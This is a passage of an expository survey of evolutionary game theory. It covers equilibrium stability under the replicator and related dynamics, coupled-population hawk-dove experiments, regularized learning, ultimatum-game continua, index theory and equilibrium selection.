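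Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, studied the range between the two cases. In their model, a weight κ of each person's payoff comes from the other population and 1 − κ from his own. For the hawk-dove game above,

ds_1/dt = s_1(1 − s_1)[1 − 2((1 − κ)s_1 + κs_2)],

and the equation for s_2 has the two shares exchanged. The eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are −1/2 and κ − 1/2. The mixture is therefore asymptotically stable whenever κ is below 1/2, although it isn't a strict equilibrium.

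The same equations describe drivers from two towns who choose between two roads. Suppose that a driver's delay on a road is (1 − κ) times the share of his own town's drivers who use it, plus κ times the share of the other town's drivers who use it. Both towns split evenly between the roads if drivers mostly delay others from their own town, but the towns end up using different roads if drivers mostly delay those from the other town.

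Benndorf and colleagues find a third possibility when the resource is worth 12 and the cost is 18. The mixture of two-thirds hawks is then stable for κ below 1/2, and complete separation is stable for κ above 2/3. For κ between these values, one population plays only hawk and the other mixes. At κ = 0.6, for example, a sixth of the second population plays hawk.

### Taylor's and Cressman's conditions

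With several populations, a static condition for stability has to specify how to compare invaders with incumbents. Peter Taylor's version of ESS requires that, at every nearby state, the equilibrium mixes earn more than the current mixes when payoffs are added across populations. Ross Cressman's version requires only that the equilibrium mix earn more than the current mix in at least one population.

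Suppose the drivers from town 2 in the two-town example drive trucks. A town 1 driver's delay is the share of town 1 on his road plus three times the share of town 2 on it. A town 2 driver's delay is the share of town 2 on his road plus only 0.2 times the share of town 1. An even split in both towns is still an equilibrium. If 10 percent of town 1's drivers switch to road 1 and 10 percent of town 2's drivers switch to road 2, road 1 becomes faster than road 2 by 0.4 for town 1 and by 0.16 for town 2. At these delays, the new mix has a lower average delay than the even split by 0.04 in town 1, and the even split has a lower average delay than the new mix by 0.016 in town 2. The even split does worse when the two differences are added, so it fails Taylor's condition. It meets Cressman's because, after every such disturbance, it does better than the new mix in at least one town.

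The even split is nevertheless stable under the replicator dynamic, with eigenvalues of about −0.89 and −0.11. Taylor's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and it depends on how we compare payoffs across populations. If town 2 measured its delays in units ten times smaller, the even split would satisfy the condition. Under the replicator dynamic, this change of units only makes town 2 adjust ten times as fast.

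Sandholm recommends Taylor's version of the ESS for populations whose members each play a pure strategy. A regular ESS of this kind is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic and under the multipopulation pairwise comparison, excess payoff and best response dynamics in Sandholm's theorem. This holds even if different populations follow different rules from the same family. Cressman's version fits a setting where all members of a population play the same mixed strategy and a group of mutants plays another. The mutants die out, whatever mixed strategies they play, exactly when Cressman's condition holds. If members of the same population don't affect each other's payoffs, both conditions pick out only strict equilibria.

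### Hawks and doves in the laboratory

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested whether people behave as the theory predicts. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Two hawks earned 0 each, two doves earned 9 each, and when a hawk met a dove the hawk earned 15 and the dove 3. The mixed equilibrium has two-thirds hawks. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes, during which students could switch strategies whenever they liked and saw their payoffs change at once. In half of the periods each student played against everyone else. In the other half the students were in two groups, and each played only against the other group. The students knew about both arrangements but not which one was in use.

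The table compares the predictions with estimates for the end of a period. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality, where 0 means equal earnings.

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in hawk share between the groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
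| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

With one population, the predicted gap of 21 points between groups is due to chance, because groups of six rarely contain equal numbers of hawks. With two populations, the groups were still moving apart when the period ended, even though one group had much to lose from this. Repetition in continuous time seems to matter. Oprea and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Friedman, with 10 to 16 rounds per game, two populations came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 percent of cases.

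The experiment supports the replicator dynamic less than it supports the broader prediction that the better-paying strategy gains players. Under the replicator dynamic, the side that starts with more hawks wins. The computer assigned starting strategies at random in each period, so this prediction could be tested. The starting point mattered when one group started above two-thirds hawks and the other below. The previous winners won again in 17 of 19 periods when the starting point favored them, and in 9 of 20 when it favored the other group. When both groups started on the same side of two-thirds, the previous winners won 10 of the 11 periods in which the other group had more hawks. The replicator dynamic predicts the opposite for these 11 periods, while the broader class of rules makes no prediction. Memory of earlier periods probably explains this last result.

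Benndorf and colleagues used the same payoffs to test their coupled model with 144 participants in six sessions. Each session had two populations of 12 people, who played for 210 seconds at each of six values of κ. The table gives the gap between the shares of hawks in the two populations, averaged over the last minute.

| Weight κ on the other population | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
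| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the sixth |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

Mixed play therefore persisted under moderate contact with another population, as the theory predicts. The populations separated less sharply near the predicted threshold, and at low κ the share of hawks was somewhat below two-thirds. At κ = 1, nearly everyone in the hawkish populations played hawk, but in several sessions almost a fifth of the dovish population did too. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some of these people accepted losses in the hope of pushing play toward the equilibrium that favored them.

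Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, suggest noise as another explanation. If people sometimes choose the worse strategy, the share of hawks in the mixed equilibrium falls toward one half and separation becomes less extreme. For example, under the logit rule with η = 1, the share of hawks in one population would be about 61 percent instead of 67. A later experiment by Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021), which covered 48 variants of coupled games with two strategies, also largely confirmed the theory, again with systematic deviations.

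### Learning algorithms

The strict-equilibrium result also applies to individual players who learn by playing a game repeatedly, such as bidding programs in online auctions. Here x_i is the probability that a player chooses strategy i, and the other players take the place of the other populations.

A common family of learning algorithms has the name "follow the regularized leader". A player keeps a score y_i for each strategy, the total that it would have earned so far. He then chooses the probabilities x that maximize

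Σ_i x_i y_i − h(x),

where h is a penalty that keeps him from putting everything on the strategy with the highest score. If h(x) = Σ_i x_i log x_i, the probabilities are proportional to e^(y_i). Then log(x_i / x_j) = y_i − y_j, which grows at the rate F_i − F_j, so in continuous time this player follows the replicator dynamic. If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the player follows a different dynamic and can drop a strategy completely in finite time.

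Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under any of these algorithms in continuous time. They assume that every equilibrium is quasistrict, which is true in almost all games. Volume is constant in the space of scores, whatever the penalty, because each score changes at a rate equal to a payoff and a player's payoffs don't depend on his own scores. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, extended the equivalence to algorithms that work in separate rounds, even if players observe only the payoffs they receive. In that setting, an equilibrium is stable and attracting with arbitrarily high probability exactly when it is strict.

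These algorithms guarantee "no regret", meaning that in the long run a player earns on average at least about as much as the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents' play. Players can satisfy this guarantee while using only dominated strategies. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) discusses a game with strategies A, B, C and D, where A always earns 1/3 more than B, and C always earns 1/3 more than D. If both players always choose the same strategy as each other, B half the time and D the other half, each earns 2/3. Always playing A or C would earn only 1/2, so neither player has any regret, even though B and D are dominated.

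Boone and Mertikopoulos looked for sets of strategies that play converges to when it doesn't converge to a single point. A set that contains some of each player's strategies is closed under better replies if, whenever play is inside it, any player who switches to a strategy outside it gets a lower payoff. For the logarithmic penalty and similar ones, they proved that play near such a set stays near it and converges to it, with probability as close to one as desired. They also proved that no other sets of this form have this property. With the logarithmic penalty and steps of constant size, the distance to the set shrinks exponentially. With the squared penalty, play reaches the set in a finite number of rounds.

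When the set contains one strategy per player, it is a strict equilibrium. A larger set arises if each player in Matching Pennies also has a third strategy whose payoff is always −2. Heads and tails never give less than −1, so together they are closed under better replies. The players learn to avoid the third strategy, but their play of the other two need not settle down. In ordinary Matching Pennies, the only set closed under better replies contains every strategy, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of them.

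## What happens when equilibria form a connected set?

With separate populations, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. Many equilibria of games played in stages can't be strict. If one player's move ends the game early, players who would have moved later can change their plans without affecting anyone's payoff. This often creates a line or region of equilibria with the same behavior. A component is a connected set of equilibria that is not part of a larger one.

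When equilibria form a line, no single point on it can be asymptotically stable, but the whole set may be. A closed set of states is asymptotically stable if populations that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it, whichever of its points they end up at.

### A small ultimatum game

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) analyzes a game in which a proposer offers either a fair split, which gives both players 2, or an unfair one, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. The responder always accepts the fair split. If the responder rejects the unfair one, both players get 0.

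Let x be the share of proposers who make the fair offer and y the share of responders who would accept the unfair one. A fair offer earns the proposer 2 and an unfair one earns 3y on average. Responders who would accept earn 1 − x more than those who would reject, because the plan matters only when an unfair offer arrives. The replicator dynamic is therefore

- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y),
- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

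The state (0, 1), where all offers are unfair and all responders accept, is a strict equilibrium. A player in either population loses 1 by deviating, so both eigenvalues are −1. Backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, also gives this state. A responder facing an unfair offer does better by accepting it, and a proposer who expects this makes the unfair offer.

The other equilibria are the states with x = 1 and y ≤ 2/3. Everyone makes the fair offer because at least a third of responders would reject an unfair one. Backward induction excludes these equilibria because rejecting an unfair offer is a mistake. But nobody makes unfair offers in these states, so responders who would reject one earn the same payoff as those who would accept.

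### Paths near the continuum

At a point (1, y) of the continuum, the eigenvalues are −(2 − 3y) and 0. Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time, and the solution is

x = K y²(1 − y),

where the starting state determines the constant K. As long as some offers are unfair, y rises. The expression y²(1 − y) is largest at y = 2/3, where it equals 4/27. A population that starts at (x_0, y_0) with y_0 < 2/3 therefore reaches the continuum if x_0 is at least (27/4) y_0²(1 − y_0). Otherwise it ends at the unfair equilibrium. The starting states that lead to fair offers fill exactly a third of the square of possible states.

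| Responders who would accept an unfair offer | Largest share of proposers who can switch to unfair offers before fair offers collapse |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 78% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 60% | 3% |
| 66.7% | 0% |

Every point with y < 2/3 is Lyapunov stable. Near it, unfair offers die out at a rate of about 2 − 3y, so they influence responders only for a limited time, and a smaller disturbance moves y by less. But y doesn't return to its old value. Suppose half the responders would accept an unfair offer, and 5 percent of proposers switch to making one. By the time all offers are fair again, 52.8 percent of responders would accept. Two more such shocks raise this share to about 56 and then 62 percent, and a fourth sends the population to the unfair equilibrium.

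The endpoint, where y = 2/3, is not even Lyapunov stable, since a few unfair offers there are enough to start the collapse, so the continuum as a whole is not asymptotically stable. Leaving out the part near the endpoint doesn't make the remaining set asymptotically stable either. If the set contains only states with y ≤ 0.6, a population at y = 0.61 is at rest just outside it and never converges to it.

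A line of equilibria can be attracting if it has no such endpoint. In *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game* (2024), mixtures of three responder types form a line of equilibria with one zero and one negative eigenvalue. The line crosses the whole triangle of population states, so there are no rest points beyond its ends. In numerical calculations, it attracts every path except those that start at two unstable rest points.

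Lyapunov stability in the small ultimatum game also depends on responders reacting weakly when little is at stake. Under the best response dynamic, if there are any unfair offers, every responder who revises chooses to accept. Starting from y = 0.5, the share who would accept passes 2/3 after about 0.4 units of time. A few unfair offers still remain then, and proposers start switching to them. Every point of the continuum is therefore unstable under this dynamic.

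A continuum of equilibria can be stable under the best response dynamic. Suppose that two neighbors contribute to a public good and each wants the total to be 1. Every split of that total is an equilibrium. If both adjust toward their best contributions, the total always converges to 1, so the line of equilibria is attracting. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a continuum to be attracting in public goods games on networks.

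### What drift does

The replicator dynamic stands still on the continuum, so even a weak additional force determines where the population goes. Gale and colleagues introduced such a force by assuming that a few people always learn the wrong thing, perhaps because they confuse the ultimatum game with another game. In a simple version, newcomers replace proposers at a rate δ_P and responders at a rate δ_R, and each newcomer picks either strategy with probability 1/2:

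- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) + δ_P(1/2 − x),
- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x) + δ_R(1/2 − y).

New proposers keep making some unfair offers, which gives responders a reason to accept and pushes y up. New responders pull y toward 1/2. When drift is weak, the share of unfair offers settles near δ_P / (2(2 − 3y)). Substituting this into the second equation shows that the two effects on y balance where

δ_R / δ_P = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

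Between y = 1/2 and y = 2/3, the right-hand side is never below 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. If responders drift less than 5.83 times as much as proposers, there is no balance point, and y rises slowly until fair offers collapse. If they drift more, there are two balance points. The one at lower y is asymptotically stable, and the other is a saddle. With a ratio of 10, these are at about 53 and 64 percent acceptance. Only the ratio matters, so fair offers can survive however weak the drift is.

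The argument works only if responders drift more than proposers. Gale and colleagues justify this by assuming that people are more careless when less is at stake. Near the continuum, a responder's plan makes almost no difference to his payoff, while a proposer who makes an unfair offer may lose a lot. They show that if carelessness falls sharply enough as the stakes rise, there is always a stable state with fair offers when noise is low.

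The argument also depends on newcomers rejecting unfair offers often enough. If an accepted unfair offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would earn 2.5 on average against evenly split responders, which is more than the 2 from a fair offer, so drift toward an even split could not sustain fair offers.

Gale and colleagues also simulated a larger game, in which players divide 40 units and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. Backward induction predicts an offer of 1. When all strategies were equally common at the start, the offer converged to 9 without noise and to 7 with noise of 0.01 in both populations. It was 9 when responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, 3 when proposers were ten times as noisy as responders, and 1 when proposers were a hundred times as noisy. In all 16 versions where noise depended on the stakes, the offer was 9. Gale and colleagues warn against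 taking this number seriously, since other kinds of noise give other offers.

The small game is less favorable to fair offers than the larger one, since equal noise eliminates them in the small game but produces an offer of 7 in the larger one. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that the small game should be derived from the full one, with a separate small game for each equilibrium that backward induction excludes.

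Drift may also explain why experiments with different games give different results. In the Best Shot game, the first player can contribute a lot to a public good and get 0.4, or contribute little and get 3.7 if the other player contributes and 0 if not. He contributes a lot only if the other player would contribute with a probability of at most 0.4/3.7, or 11 percent. The equilibria in which he contributes a lot therefore form a small continuum, and drift toward an even split pushes the population out of it. Gale and colleagues point out that in Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth's experiments, play came close to backward induction in the Best Shot game but not in the ultimatum game. The comparison doesn't test drift directly, because the experiments didn't measure it.

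### Strict equilibrium sets

*Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extends strict equilibrium to sets. A closed set of Nash equilibria is a strict equilibrium set if the state stays in the set whenever one population switches to any other mix that gives it the same payoff. A set with only one state meets this condition exactly when that state is a strict equilibrium.

The continuum of equilibria in the ultimatum game is not a strict equilibrium set. When all offers are fair, responders lose nothing by all becoming willing to accept unfair ones, but this leads to (1, 1), which isn't an equilibrium. Suppose instead that a fair offer pays the proposer 3.5. Unfair offers never pay more than 3, so every state with x = 1 is an equilibrium. Responders can change their plans in any way without leaving this set, so it is a strict equilibrium set. It is also asymptotically stable,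 because unfair offers die out whatever responders plan to do.

Balkenborg and Schlag (2007), in *On the evolutionary selection of sets of Nash equilibria*, considered a large class of dynamics, including all smooth enough rules under which strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates. They proved that if each connected part of an asymptotically stable set of rest points contains a pure state, in which each population uses only one strategy, then the set is a strict equilibrium set.

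At a pure state, the other populations don't react when one population changes its mix of strategies. If that population has an equally good alternative to its current strategy, every mixture of the two is a rest point, so an asymptotically stable set that contains the pure state must contain all these mixtures too. At a mixed state, the other populations may react, and the argument fails, as it does for Matching Pennies under Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamic.

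Conversely, Balkenborg and Schlag proved that every strict equilibrium set is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. For the other dynamics in their class, they proved this only for two-player games and for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

### The index of a component

A test based on an integer called the index also applies to sets without a pure state. At an isolated equilibrium with no zero eigenvalues, the index is +1 if the replicator dynamic has an even number of positive real eigenvalues in tangent directions, and −1 if the number is odd. In the coordination game, the two strict equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1.

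To find the index of a component, one changes the payoffs slightly so that the equilibria become isolated and adds up the indices of those near the component. The sum doesn't depend on which small change one makes. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) notes that the indices of all the components of a game add up to +1.

The continuum in the ultimatum game has index 0. If responders who plan to accept get a tiny bonus, accepting is always better, and no equilibrium remains near the continuum. If responders who plan to reject get a bonus of ε instead, two equilibria appear nearby. One is strict and has index +1. The other is a saddle with index −1, at which a share 1 − ε of offers is fair and two thirds of responders would accept. Strong responder drift also creates a stable point and a saddle, which is why those two rest points can appear and disappear together.

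*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) shows that in almost any game played in stages, the index of a component is the product of two numbers. The first comes from the game that remains after deleting every path people don't follow, and it is always +1 or −1. The second depends on how people would respond off the path of play. For the fair offers, the second number must be 0, so the index is 0 because of how people would respond to offers nobody makes.

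Demichelis and Ritzberger (2000, published 2003) prove in *From evolutionary to strategic stability* that if a component is asymptotically stable under some dynamic in a broad class, its index must equal its Euler characteristic. For a set divided into corners, edges and triangles, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles. It is 1 for a point, 1 for a line segment (two ends and one edge) and 0 for a closed loop. The fair offers have index 0 and Euler characteristic 1, so no dynamic in the class makes them asymptotically stable as a set.

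The condition comes from a classical result in topology. Any asymptotically stable set has a region around it that paths enter but never leave. If the motion varies continuously with the state, the indices of the rest points in that region must add up to its Euler characteristic, which equals that of the set. For this to apply to the game, the set must also contain every rest point in the region, and the dynamic must respond to payoffs closely enough that the index of its rest points equals the index of the equilibria. Rules based on small samples can move people away from a strict equilibrium, so they break the link between the two indices.

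The index explains some of the disagreements between rules about whether mixed equilibria are stable. With two populations, the mixed equilibrium of the hawk-dove game has index −1, so no rule in the class can make it asymptotically stable. The mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies has index +1, and some rules do make it stable.

The condition also connects dynamic stability to strategic stability. If an asymptotically stable component has a nonzero Euler characteristic, its index is also nonzero, and Demichelis and Ritzberger prove that the component then contains a strategically stable set. When players make small mistakes of any kind, the game still has an equilibrium near that set, even though the dynamic model doesn't assume that players reason about mistakes. If the Euler characteristic is zero, a slight change in the dynamic can remove every rest point near the component, so its stability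 is not robust.

*Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games* (1993) proves a similar result for groups of strategies within which play may never settle. If play converges to such a group under a class of dynamics that includes the replicator dynamic, the group contains a strategically stable set.

### Backward induction in longer games

In a game of perfect information, players move one at a time and know all earlier moves. *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games* (Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels, 2002) shows that in almost all such games every component has Euler characteristic 1. The component that contains the backward induction solution has index +1, and every other component has index 0. A component with a nonzero index contains a strategically stable set, and every such set contains an equilibrium that leads to the backward induction solution. Since that solution is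 unique in almost all these games, no other component can have a nonzero index. Therefore, only the backward induction component can be asymptotically stable.

Whether a connected set of equilibria, called a component, is locally stable depends on the game. Cressman and Schlag (1998), in *The dynamic (In) stability of backwards induction*, studied the replicator dynamic with rare shocks that slightly change the share of each strategy. In the working-paper version, Schlag and Cressman prove that if all strategies are in use at the start, people end up playing a Nash equilibrium, and that at most one component attracts all such populations that start near it. If such a component exists, play in it follows backward induction. One always exists when there are at most three decisions in a row. In a longer game they study, some paths that start close to the backward induction component lead away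 and never return. In a later version, Cressman and Schlag describe the games where the dynamic fully justifies backward induction as simple ones, with two players and two actions at each decision.

Problems can arise with more players, as in a three-player game that Demichelis and colleagues use to illustrate the shape of components. The first player can stop, which gives the three players (5, 0, 0), or continue. The second can then stop, which gives (0, 3, 3), or let the third choose between (9, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). By backward induction, the third would choose (9, 1, 2), so the second would stop, and so the first stops. If a share q of second players would stop and a share r of third players would choose (9, 1, 2), a first player earns (1 − q)(1 + 8r) on average by continuing. The equilibria are exactly the states in which all first players stop and this payoff is at most 5.

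At the equilibrium with q = 0 and r = 1/2, first players are just indifferent between stopping and continuing. If 1 percent of them continue and 1 percent of second players stop, third players learn under the replicator dynamic to choose (9, 1, 2), which makes continuing attractive to first players. Second players earn more by stopping, but few of them stop at first, so there are few to imitate. The share of first players who continue rises above 90 percent before enough second players stop to bring it back to zero. The component attracts the population in the end, but it isn't Lyapunov stable, even though its index and Euler characteristic are equal.

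Whether fair offers last also depends on the kind of disturbance. In the small ultimatum game, a series of small shocks can move a population from fair offers to the unfair equilibrium, but sufficiently small shocks cannot move it back if the population recovers between them. By this standard, the unfair equilibrium, which backward induction predicts, is more stable. Fair offers can last if the disturbances always pull responders toward an even split, as in the model of Gale and colleagues.

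Finite populations can behave differently. Xu (2013), in *The Instability of Backward Induction in Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied games in which players take turns deciding whether to stop. If different players end the game in the two equilibrium components, the component that backward induction excludes can be evolutionarily stable at any population size, and the backward induction component may not be stable in large populations.

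## What if the test keeps several equilibria, or none?

Even when equilibria are isolated points, the stability test often does not select exactly one. Both strict equilibria pass in the coordination game, and two of the three equilibria pass in Zeeman's game. In other games no equilibrium passes, and the population keeps changing.

### Basins and risk dominance

In the coordination game, the second strategy takes over whenever more than a third of the population plays it at the start. If every starting state is equally likely, this happens with probability 2/3. An analyst who has to choose one equilibrium could therefore choose the one with the larger basin of attraction.

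John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed another criterion, risk dominance. Suppose a player doesn't know which of two strategies his opponent will use and gives each a probability of 1/2. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy is the better reply to that belief. In the coordination game, the first strategy would earn 0.5 on average and the second 1, so the second equilibrium is risk dominant. With one population and two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin, because its basin contains the even split.

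A larger basin doesn't imply a higher payoff. In a stag hunt, each of two hunters goes after either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare. Suppose a stag hunter earns 5 with a partner and 0 alone, while a hare hunter earns 4 if the other goes for the stag and 2 if both go for hares. If a share p of the population hunts stags, stag hunting pays 5p and hare hunting pays 2 + 2p. The difference is 3p − 2, as in the coordination game, so the replicator dynamic is the same. But the stag equilibrium, which has the smaller basin, pays 5, while the hare equilibrium pays 2.

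With two populations the boundary between the basins is a curve. Let p and q be the shares of stag hunters in the two populations. The replicator dynamic is then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 2) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 2).

The ratio of p²(1 − p) to q²(1 − q) never changes along a path. At the mixed equilibrium, where both shares are 2/3, the ratio is 1, so any path into that equilibrium must keep it at 1. Apart from the diagonal p = q, this gives the curve

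p + q = p² + pq + q².

States above the curve lead to stag hunting and states below it to hare hunting. If 90 percent of one population hunts stags, for example, 40 percent in the other is enough to lead to stag hunting, but 30 percent is not. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, computed the area below the curve as (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.736 of the square.

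Panageas and Piliouras also use basins to judge how well a game turns out on average. They weight the payoff at each equilibrium by the size of its basin and compare the best outcome with this average, rather than with the worst equilibrium. In the two-population version of the coordination game, the average payoff from a random start is 0.736 · 2 + 0.264 · 1 = 1.736, so the best outcome is 1.15 times the average. If the second equilibrium gives a payoff of w instead of 2, the best outcome is w times the worse of the two strict equilibria, but they show that it is never more than about 1.21 times the average.

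In another of their examples, n players each choose one of n machines and want a short queue. It is an equilibrium for everyone to randomize evenly, but the longest queue then grows with n. Under the replicator dynamic, almost every starting point leads to one player per machine, which is the best outcome. The proof covers congestion games with linear costs and shows that each path converges to a single equilibrium, even when the equilibria form a continuum.

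These averages depend on the assumption that all starting states are equally likely. If a population has played the first strategy for generations, we learn little from the size of the other basin.

### Rare mistakes

In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, developed models in which the starting point doesn't matter in the long run. As Myatt and Wallace (2002) describe these models in *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents*, people choose best responses to what they observe of the population's play, but occasionally make mistakes. Enough mistakes at once can move the population from one equilibrium to another. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become very rare.

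Suppose ten people play the coordination game in rounds. Each plays the best response to the shares in the previous round, but has a 5 percent chance of playing the other strategy by mistake. If everyone is playing the first strategy, four people must make mistakes in the same round for the second strategy to become better, which happens about once in 970 rounds. If everyone is playing the second strategy, seven must make mistakes, which happens about once in 12 million rounds. The population therefore spends nearly all its time at the second equilibrium, wherever it starts. As mistakes become rarer, the ratio between the two waiting times grows without limit.

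The waiting times also grow with the population. With 30 people, eleven must make mistakes at the same time to leave the first equilibrium, which takes about 9 million rounds. In a large population, the starting point can therefore determine the outcome for longer than anyone will observe it, so stochastic stability is most useful for small groups that interact often.

### A game on which the criteria disagree

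With two strategies, counting mistakes also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. With three strategies, the criteria can select different equilibria, as they do in Young's game, whose payoff matrix has the rows (6, 0, 0), (5, 7, 5) and (0, 5, 8).

The third strategy is risk dominant against each of the others. When the opponent is equally likely to play the second or the third, the second earns 6 and the third earns 6.5. When the opponent is equally likely to play the first or the third, the first earns 3 and the third earns 4. The third strategy also has the highest equilibrium payoff, but it does not have the largest basin of attraction.

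| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff when everyone plays it | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Basin under the replicator dynamic | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| Basin under the best response dynamic | 2% | 75% | 23% |
| Share of mistakes needed to leave | 12.5% | 40% | 37.5% |

The last row shows why the second equilibrium is stochastically stable. If everyone plays the third strategy and three eighths of them (37.5 percent) switch by mistake to the first, the third strategy earns 8 · 5/8 = 5. The second strategy also earns 5, because it does equally well against both, and any further mistakes make it the best reply. The population leaves the second equilibrium only if 40 percent switch by mistake to the third strategy, so it moves from the third equilibrium to the second more easily than back. Risk dominance misses this because it compares only two strategies at a time, and here mistaken use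 of the first strategy lowers the third's payoff enough to make the second the best reply.

A small change in payoffs reverses this comparison. If two players of the third strategy earn 8.2 each instead of 8, 39.0 percent of players must deviate to leave the third equilibrium and 38.5 percent to leave the second. The third equilibrium is then stochastically stable, although the second still has the largest basin under the replicator dynamic, about half of the triangle. People who best respond to samples of two players end up at the third equilibrium with either payoff. Choosing one of these criteria therefore requires an assumption about where people start, how they adjust or how long they play.

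### Where groups end up in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether a group ends up where its starting point implies. In the early 1990s John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups play games with several strict equilibria that differ in payoff. In one game, each player chose a number and did best by matching the group's median. The first round's median persisted in every later round. In another game, everyone earned more when the group's minimum was higher, but a player earned less by choosing a number above that minimum. Each number from 1 to 7 was a strict equilibrium, and choices quickly fell to 1, which pays the least.

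Refinements can't explain this, because strict equilibria pass all of them. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argued that the pattern fits predictions based on Maynard Smith's idea of evolutionary stability. In a large group, a single cautious player lowers the minimum, which reduces the payoff of everyone who chose a higher number, so an equilibrium with a high number withstands very few deviations.

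van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested the boundary between two basins directly. They calculated it from fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best responds to the average of past play. As predicted, groups that started with small differences ended at different equilibria, and Van Huyck and his co-authors describe striking cases where a minor accident at the start grew into a lasting failure to coordinate.

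*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines eight earlier stag hunt experiments, with 970 subjects in 90 sessions. It measures the basin of stag by the largest probability of meeting a hare hunter up to which hunting stag is the better choice, which is 1/3 with the payoffs above. Across payoffs, the share of stag choices ranged from 41 to 91 percent in the first round and from 0 to 100 percent by the eighth. Behavior therefore moved toward the two pure equilibria, as the replicator dynamic predicts.

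Stag hunting was more common where its basin was larger, and the relation grew stronger with experience. In the two treatments where stag was risk dominant, most subjects chose it by the eighth round. In the others, the share choosing stag ranged from 0 to 100 percent across sessions, perhaps partly because some sessions started with far more stag hunters than others. An earlier experiment, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, used three games with the same basin for stag, 0.2, but with payoff differences that varied by a factor of about 3.3. Under the replicator dynamic, this factor changes only the speed of adjustment.

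Experience from other games also affects which equilibrium players reach, but a population state doesn't include it. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had subjects play a series of similar stag hunts, and once a convention emerged, play converged to the equilibrium with the higher payoff. In contrast, Dal Bó and colleagues found that subjects given sixteen stag hunts at the same time hunted stag less often in games with medium-sized basins of attraction than subjects who played one game at a time.

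Groups also diverge outside university laboratories. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran a public goods game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Fixed groups of five played ten rounds. Their contributions split early into a high path and a low one, and few groups converged afterward. If about 60 percent of a group's members contributed more than the norm early on, the group was very likely to finish on the high path. In the standard version of this game, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium for people who care only about their own earnings, so the high path probably reflects a wish to match what others give. The basins here may therefore depend on preferences that the money payoffs don't include.

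### Games in which no equilibrium is stable

In the hypercycle, where each of n strategies earns 1 against the one before it in a circle, adding strategies makes the only equilibrium, equal shares, unstable. If a disturbance changes the shares by z, the payoff to strategy i changes by z_{i−1}. Since the changes sum to zero, the linearized replicator dynamic is simply

dz_i/dt = z_{i−1}/n.

With n strategies, the Jacobian's eigenvalues for tangent directions are the n-th roots of 1, except 1 itself, divided by n. The largest real part is cos(2π/n)/n, which is −1/6 for three strategies, 0 for four and 0.062 for five.

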